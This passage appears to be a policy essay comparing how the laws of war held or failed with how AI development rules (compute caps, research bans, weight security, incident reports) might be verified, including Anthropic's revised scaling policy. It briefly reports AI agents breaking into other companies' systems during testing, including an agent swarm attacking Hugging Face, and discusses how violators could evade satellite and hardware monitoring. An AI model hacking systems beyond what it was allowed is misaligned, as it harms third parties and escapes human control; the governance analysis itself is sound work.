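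UN specialists went to Iran in March 1984, examined patients and unexploded bombs, and confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. The Security Council condemned the attacks that month but did not name Iraq for another two years. Western governments tightened controls on chemical exports, and in 1985 fifteen countries began coordinating these controls in what became the Australia Group. But Iraq already had much of the equipment it needed, a good deal of it from West German companies.

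The United States went on helping Iraq. CIA documents that *Foreign Policy* reported on in 2013 show that American officials gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions in 1988 while knowing that Iraq was using gas. That March, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. American officials suggested at first that Iran shared the blame, and in May the Security Council told both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons.

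Three years later Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait, although it still had thousands of chemical shells and bombs. The coalition could have destroyed Iraq's government, and the American secretary of state, James Baker, had warned of severe consequences. Fear of retaliation may not be the whole explanation, because Iraq's army was also collapsing too fast to organise much. Still, the same government had used gas for years against an enemy that could hardly retaliate.

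### Civilians

Prisoners have some protection from mistreatment because their own army may hold enemy prisoners, a protection that civilians under fire usually lack. Wallace suggests this is one reason studies find that democracies treat prisoners, but not civilians, better than other states do. Democracies mostly fight abroad, where the enemy can capture their soldiers but cannot reach their towns.

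In December 2025, the ICRC's *From New York to Beijing* described respect for the laws of war as "in crisis". The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan help explain why.

Hamas and its allies killed close to 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, most of them civilians, and took around 240 hostages. By the end of November 2025, Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had reported more than 70,000 Palestinians killed since the attack. The UN human rights office checked a sample of 8,119 deaths from the first months of the war and found that nearly 70% were women and children. Israel says that Hamas causes civilian deaths by operating in and under homes, schools and hospitals. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, a finding Israel rejects.

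In *War Unbound*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2024) argues that Israel has also stretched the rule on proportionality. The rule applies to each attack separately, but an Israeli government spokesman compared the civilian harm with the aim of destroying Hamas altogether. If the aim is a country's survival, almost any single strike will pass such a test. Hathaway thinks the United States made this easier after 2001 by widening its list of lawful targets to include businesses that help finance an enemy.

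In Ukraine, UN monitors counted about 2,500 civilian deaths in 2025, more than in either of the two previous years. They attributed nearly all of the year's casualties to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory. Russia denies targeting civilians. But when it began its mass missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power stations in October 2022, President Vladimir Putin described them as a response to the bombing of the bridge to Crimea. Ukraine has hit back at Russian refineries and power plants, but this has not stopped the strikes. A UN commission found in 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had hunted individual civilians. Russian channels posted videos of some of these attacks online, so the attacks evidently did not depend on secrecy.

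Sudan's war, between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), has had far less attention. The UN human rights office documented at least 3,384 civilian deaths in the first half of 2025 and expects the true number to be much higher. When the RSF took the city of El Fasher that October, the World Health Organization cited reports that more than 460 patients and companions were massacred at one hospital. The RSF denied this, though its own fighters had filmed themselves killing people in the city. UN experts say there are credible allegations that the United Arab Emirates armed the RSF. The Emirates deny it, and their Western partners have put little public pressure on them.

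Hathaway argues that even weakened laws of war have made wars less cruel than they would otherwise be, because governments know that violations can have consequences abroad. That may be true, but nobody can observe the same war without the law. The evidence from these three wars is at least consistent with the less hopeful view that governments and armed groups tolerate criticism when they think victory is worth it.

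### The conditions that the failures share

Five conditions recur in these wars. The table shows which of them were present in the older cases.

| Case | War for survival or annihilation | Victims' side could not answer in kind | Large expected gain | Hidden conduct | Outsiders who looked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners | Yes | Yes, in 1941 | Yes | Partly | No, but they had no leverage |
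| Japan's prisoners | Partly | Yes, because Japan disowned its own prisoners | Some, through forced labour | Yes | No |
| City bombing | Yes | Only late in the war | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Submarine warfare | Yes | Only small neutral states | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Iraq's gas | Yes, as Iraq saw it | Largely | Yes | No | Yes |

In nearly every case, breaking the rule offered a large expected gain, and at least one side saw the war as a fight for survival. These conditions reinforce each other, because a government that fears destruction cares less about the future and will take almost any advantage now. The victims' inability to retaliate matters a great deal in the cases of prisoners and gas. But bombing shows that two sides able to retaliate can also provoke each other into worse violations, particularly if their armed forces already want to break the rule.

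Secrecy was decisive only in Japan's camps. Regular visits there might have saved many lives, which is presumably why Tokyo refused them. Elsewhere, better information would have helped much less. Keitel had an accurate account of the law in front of him when he approved the treatment of Soviet prisoners. UN specialists established the facts about the gas attacks in 1984, but the attacks continued for four more years because no government with influence over Iraq was willing to make it stop.

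## Which AI rules could be kept without inspection

Rules on AI development could fail for the same reasons as the rules on gas, prisoners and submarines, but some of the proposed rules are much more exposed than others. Most proposals fall into six groups:

- A cap on very large training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and researchers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations.
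- A ban or pause on using AI to build better AI. Some versions also ban certain human research, such as work on more efficient training methods.
- Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model.
- Tests for dangerous abilities before a developer uses or releases a model.
- Reports of serious incidents, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers.
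- Bans on named capabilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one of the strictest versions of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

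In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also consider milder rules, such as regular tests of the most capable models. They warn that a developer can follow a technical rule without achieving its purpose. For example, a model trained below the cap may still be dangerous.

### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. A site of this size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and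 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single study that used a computer program to look for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government can make a data centre harder to find if it wants to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

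Chip sales are another source of information. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. New chips are easier to track than old ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the special memory they need.

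Outsiders can also test a model once its developer releases it. But Baker and colleagues point out that a developer may use other models privately, and that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the result.

The hardest thing to observe is what the chips are being used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that even spies and hackers could give a government a reliable, continuous view of all the work in a rival's data centres. From outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Small experiments, new research methods and the private use of a finished model leave even fewer traces.

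### What the verification proposals would add

Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking large-scale AI work into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator will cheat on whichever part is easiest, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

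They propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually cover all four parts:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Devices on the network | They copy the data that chips exchange, for confidential analysis | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors near the chips | They measure power use and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
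| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use for other purposes |

Nobody knows how well the last three would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

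The technical layers also have to protect secrets, because no developer wants inspectors to steal its model. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this. As a data centre works, its hardware produces short codes, each matching one exact piece of data without revealing it. The developer later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and secured together. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the neutral centre.

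Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assessment assumed rapid progress in algorithms and training spread across many sites, both of which would make verification harder. The forecast depends on governments paying for the work. Some research has continued since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, which would supply raw evidence for later checks.

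Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments that refuse inspectors therefore have to rely on satellites, chip records, spies and insiders for now.

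### Inspection inside the European Union

The European Union can already inspect AI models. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, its executive, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model and order its provider to reduce the risks. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

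The European Commission's guide to this part of the Act, *Article 92*, adds that the Commission may appoint independent experts and ask for source code. A draft of the detailed procedures also listed model weights and access to the computers that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Companies must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These powers are much stronger than those of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which normally needs the accused side's consent.

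The first test of the Commission's new powers came within months, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Both developers disclosed this, and the Commission asked them about it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, with some arguing that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month.

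The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office cannot judge whether a company is meeting its obligations without reliable information about what the company's models can do and how it trained them. The Commission can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, but only if it notices them. Its power also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. The Act exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let European officials inspect a secret state project. EU inspection can therefore help enforce rules on companies, but it does little to reassure rival governments about each other.

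### Sorting the rules

The history of the laws of war suggests four questions about any rule that inspectors cannot check: how many people could break it alone, whether others would notice a breach, whether the victim could retaliate in kind, and how much the violator would gain. The table applies these questions to the proposed rules, assuming inspectors have no access, and puts research methods in a separate row. The ratings are the author's analysis.

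| Proposed rule | How many can break it alone? | Does a breach show? | Can the victim answer in kind? | Gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on giant training runs | Few, because a run needs thousands of chips and approval from the top | Partly, because satellites show the site but not the work | Yes, if it has enough chips | Very large if a bigger model brings a lasting lead |
| Pause on AI that builds better AI | Few now, but more as capable models spread | Rarely, because the work happens in private | Yes, but perhaps too late to catch up | Very large, because each improvement may speed up the next |
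| Ban on certain research methods | Thousands, because many experiments need only a few chips | Rarely, because the experiments look like ordinary work | Yes, but it may not know that it has a reason to | Small for most discoveries, large when they add up |
| Security for model weights | Many, because one disloyal or careless insider may be enough | Rarely, because a thief leaves the original in place | No, because weakening its own security mainly hurts itself | Small, mostly money and convenience |
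| Tests before use | Few, because managers decide when to use a model | Partly for public releases, hardly at all for private use | Yes, by skipping its own tests, which adds to the danger | Moderate, perhaps some weeks or months of lead |
| Incident reports | Few or many, depending on who knows about the incident | Only if a victim or an insider speaks | Poorly, because withholding its own reports costs the violator little | Usually small, mostly less embarrassment and fewer fines |
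| Bans on named capabilities | Many, because a small team can retrain an existing model | Sometimes in released models, rarely in secret ones | A rival state often can, but the public cannot | Large for weapons, small for most products |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, support several entries in the first column. They studied devices that would enforce rules on AI chips and asked how many a violator would have to defeat. Breaking a rule on developing models would require defeating a large number, breaking a rule on using or retraining models would require only a few, and stealing a powerful model might require only one.

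No rule does well on all four questions. The cap on training runs has few possible violators, but they would have the most to gain from breaking it. Many developers could violate a rule on securing model weights, but they have their own reasons to keep their most valuable files from thieves. In Morrow's terms, security is closer to an issue on which neither side gains by violating the rule, so governments may get decent compliance even though they can see very little. But developers may protect only against the thefts that would hurt them, and not spend the extra money needed to protect everyone else.

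Rules requiring developers to report incidents also look more promising than one would expect, given how hard it is for outsiders to see violations. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may notice, and it has no duty of loyalty to the developer. Incidents that harm nobody outside the developer are much easier to hide.

### A cap on giant training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to a cap of 10^27 operations, the limit in two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and neither admits inspectors. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the cap. A country would need around 80,000 chips, drawing about 80 MW, to pass the cap within a year. The country would struggle to hide a new site of that size, and its leaders would have to approve the project and trust a large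 staff to keep quiet.

However, the violator could avoid building anything by switching a legal data centre to training. Both countries have large ones that run existing models. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to detect the switch from measurements such as power use if the operator was trying to deceive the observer. The other side might learn the truth from a spy, or when an unexpectedly capable model appeared, but the violator could keep the model secret. Gas is harder to use in secret because soldiers usually find out very quickly that the enemy has used it.

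If the breach did come to light, Baker and colleagues list several ways the victim could respond: breaking the rule in return, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or military attacks. A country with enough chips could start its own giant training run, but it would be months behind. That delay weakens reciprocity if the violator can use its new model to extend its lead.

Whether inspectors are needed also depends on the level of the cap. The draft treaty sets it at 10^24 operations, which 100 H100s in a shipping container could reach in less than ten months. The treaty therefore forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, since 16 would need about five years. No satellite can find such small groups of chips, so a cap this low depends on inspectors.

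A high cap would not stay useful for long either, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in less than two at the fastest. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 5,000-chip sites, which would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

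A high cap is still the proposal most like the ban on gas. Two governments might keep to it for a few years without inspectors if dangerous models still needed giant data centres and each government thought the other would probably discover a breach in time to respond.

### A ban on research methods

A cap on computing would need some limit on research to last, because better methods let developers do more with the computing they are allowed. These improvements can also come suddenly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

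*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing such discoveries take. It covers 36 innovations that developers used in training two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed half of them.

A researcher who wanted to break the ban could rent a server with eight chips, test an idea over a few days and write the result on a single page. The company renting out the server would see an ordinary job. No rival would notice a loss, and the researcher could later take the idea to another employer without copying any files. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of chips this small.

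The ban has some points in its favour. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people can do this research at the highest level, which is few compared with an army. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. A legal ban would discourage investors and most law-abiding scientists. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

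Scher lists 28 ways to support a ban, including interviews, sting operations and software that reads developers' code. For detecting secret projects, Scher puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers informants 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could persuade an AI researcher to report a secret project, but a researcher working alone has no colleagues to report them. If AI systems take over most of the work, even large secret projects will have fewer human witnesses.

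The ban would also create a lot of noise. If a Chinese developer released a surprisingly good model, the American government could not easily tell whether the developer had used a forbidden method, collected better data or used an old idea it had never published. Even proof of forbidden research would not show whether the state had ordered it. Governments faced the same doubt when prisoners died at the front, and here too a mistaken response could start a spiral of retaliation.

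This puts the ban near the bottom of Morrow's ranking, with the rules on prisoners and civilians. But the worst failures in his data were state policy. Here too, a government that used forbidden methods in its largest data centres would do more damage than a few people testing ideas on rented servers. States might therefore do better to focus on banning the use of new methods in large training runs. Far fewer people could break that rule, though checking compliance would require reading the code.

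### Whether the comparison with war holds

The laws of war mostly limit how enemies fight, while a cap on AI could limit the contest itself. Two armies that spare their prisoners can both still hope to win, but a country that stops training larger models may be giving up what it is competing for. In the earlier repeated game, a violator gained 2 at once and lost 18 later if the enemy noticed. If the immediate gain were more than 18, even certain detection would not deter the violator. A breach that produced a permanent lead might also leave the victim unable to retaliate, in which case the violator would lose nothing later.

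This objection is serious for caps and research bans, but much weaker for rules on testing, security and incident reports. Those rules leave developers free to compete, much as the rules on prisoners leave armies free to fight.

Whether caps could be kept without inspection depends partly on what leaders believe. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control and kill its own citizens has no reason to build it first, but one that considers the danger small will expect to gain enormously from doing so. Rivals cannot easily tell which view a government holds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the danger, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

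Governments could also try to enforce limits by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that this would need little cooperation, but that each side would have to see what the other was doing. Monitoring is easier while leading models need many thousands of chips. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

Another objection is that software copies easily. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are on computers around the world, whereas a state that breaks a ceasefire can stop shooting. Reciprocity is therefore a poor way to protect weights, because retaliation cannot undo a leak. Easy copying matters less for a cap on training, since a stolen model does not come with the chips needed to train a better one. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent others from gaining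 a particular ability. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Unlike armies, companies cannot court-martial anyone, and their engineers can resign and join a competitor. But a government can seize a company's records and fine it, as the EU's new powers show, while no authority has such power over states at war. The comparison with war therefore makes rules on companies look harder to enforce than they are. The comparison is more accurate when the developer is a state, or when a government protects its companies because it wants them to win.

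Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, draws lessons for AI weapons from past bans on expanding bullets and gas. States banned expanding bullets in 1899, but many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars between European nations. The gas ban grew stronger over time, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention backed it with an international body of inspectors. Trabucco concludes that a ban needs credible verification and must apply in every war.

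The history of gas warfare only partly supports this. In the Second World War, half a century before there were inspectors, enemies that could retaliate with gas refrained from using it on each other, but the ban did little to protect countries that could not retaliate. A cap that only the United States and China could enforce by retaliation would leave other countries with similarly little protection.

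Trabucco names four obstacles to rules on AI weapons: states cannot agree on a definition, the same software has civilian uses, rivals fear falling behind, and algorithms leave few physical traces. All four apply to a ban on research methods. A cap on training is a number, so it avoids most of the definition problem, and a giant data centre is easier to see than an algorithm. But rivals would still fear falling behind, and Trabucco warns that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. A cap will be much harder to keep than the ban on gas was if governments come to believe they cannot do without the most capable AI, since generals in the Second World War could do without gas.

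## Reciprocity and reputation among AI developers and states

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made voluntary public safety commitments that no law enforces and that outsiders have mostly had no power to check. A developer that keeps one does so for its own reasons, such as concern for its reputation or the hope that rivals will show the same restraint. The record is short, but it is the most direct evidence on whether reciprocity and reputation can support AI rules without inspectors.

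### What companies disclosed about their White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models. The government set up no way to monitor whether they did.

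Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

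The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document from the company, which may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Silence about security is especially easy to excuse, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on weight security, so a company can disclose something about it.

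High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because many companies made no such products and passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Research on treaties has the same selection problem, and the scores cannot show whether any company changed its conduct because of its promise.

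### The Seoul promises two years later

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Each would publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

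Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had frameworks by the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft and said it would revise it within three months, but took six. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also urged the French signatory Mistral to publish a full framework.

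Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing against existential risks, such as losing control of very advanced AI.

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made stopping depend on what competitors did. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for cases where a rival continues.

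The Future of Life Institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its grades depend on the panel's judgement. But anyone can check the finding about pause promises against the companies' own policies, and Anthropic has explained its change in detail.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

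Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

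In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Governments had done little.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Washington had instead given priority to competitiveness and growth.
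- **One company could not build the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

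The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match their safety, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

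These commitments don't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or reveals too little for anyone to judge whether it is. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything.

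The criticism became more organised before Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so they are unlikely to all want the same policy.

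Anthropic announced and defended the February change in public, so "quietly" is unfair. It had also always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it made the change before the old rule had forced it to stop. But a promise to stop gives rivals and the public little reassurance if the company can withdraw it once stopping looks expensive. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July.

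### A failure of reciprocity or of reputation?

Anthropic made its original promise unilaterally and gave it up because of what it expected its rivals to do. The company says it cannot hold back unless its rivals do, which sounds like reciprocity, but no rival had promised anything in return, so Anthropic was not responding to a broken agreement.

In the terms of Morrow's model of soldiers, Anthropic describes itself as vulnerable, meaning it feared being the only one to keep the rule, while its critics think it was tempted. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because a company with either motive would drop the same promise and could give the same explanation.

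The new conditional commitments are closer to real reciprocity, but their conditions are very demanding. Anthropic will match its competitors' restraint only if it has strong evidence that all of them are being careful. The Hague Conventions had a similar weakness, because a single outsider could release everyone else from them. Anthropic's commitment is even more fragile, because a rival can release Anthropic from it just by keeping its own safety work private.

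Only concern for its reputation could have made Anthropic keep its original promise, and that concern was too weak. The company evidently expected to lose less by disappointing its supporters than it might lose by having to stop. The same probably applies to the other three developers that weakened their promises, though not all of them have explained themselves as fully.

### The arithmetic of a race

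In the repeated game from the discussion of war, restraint is worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least the immediate gain from a violation divided by the later loss if it is detected. The table starts from the earlier example and changes two of its invented payoffs, T for breaking the rule alone and P for when both sides break it.

| Situation | T | P | Immediate gain from breaking the rule | Later loss if the rival notices | Required chance of detection |
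|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| A race with a large prize | 23 | 1 | 20 | 18 | 1.11 |
| A large prize, but a disastrous race | 23 | −17 | 20 | 180 | 0.11 |

In the second row the required chance of detection is above 1, so no amount of monitoring is enough. In the third row the prize is just as large, but both sides expect an unrestrained race to be so harmful that the prospect of starting one deters them. The required chance falls back to 0.11, as in the original example.

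Between these extremes, small changes in P matter a great deal. With T at 23, inspectors who caught every violation could sustain restraint if P were about 0.8 or lower. If they caught only half, P would have to be about −1.4 or lower. Whether people think a limit on AI could hold therefore depends heavily on how bad they think an unrestrained race would be.

Each side acts on its own estimate of P. If one government thinks the race would be a disaster and the other thinks it would only be expensive, the second will break the rule, and the first can expect it to. Better satellites would not resolve this disagreement. Shared evidence of danger might, but Anthropic's experience with its thresholds suggests that such evidence is often unclear, even inside one company.

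The danger may also reduce T, the payoff from breaking the rule alone. A side that did so could lose control of what it builds and then would not get the prize. If leaders on both sides believed this firmly enough, T would fall below the payoff from mutual restraint, and neither would want to break the rule.

The calculation also assumes that the game continues after a violation. Suppose instead that a violator has a chance w of winning the race permanently. The loser can then no longer retaliate, and the winner does at least as well as it did under mutual restraint. The violator therefore faces retaliation only if it doesn't win, so the required chance of detection in the third row rises to at least 0.11/(1 − w). That is 0.22 if w is 0.5, but 1.11 if w is 0.9. Since a probability can't exceed 1, deterrence fails again in the second case, even though both sides still dread the race.

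Nobody knows how likely a decisive win is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests no lead has been decisive so far. But he thinks AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If that process gives the leading developer an advantage, past leads are a poor guide to how decisive future ones will be.

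### Amodei's conditional plan

Amodei has proposed a way to move from unilateral restraint to shared rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first version of the proposal, appeared in September and had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and made the other two depend on others.

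One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. In terms of the repeated game, he was trying to lower his rivals' estimates of P.

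Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement, and let the government control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

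Anthropic also took some steps alone, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional staff into safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on future ones. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

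The shorter wait is what one would expect from the repeated game. A developer acting alone bears the whole burden of waiting and cannot count on anyone to follow, so it offers a short wait and asks for a law requiring a longer one from everybody. The six-week delay is a greater sacrifice, but rivals may doubt even that, because they cannot see when Anthropic would otherwise have started training.

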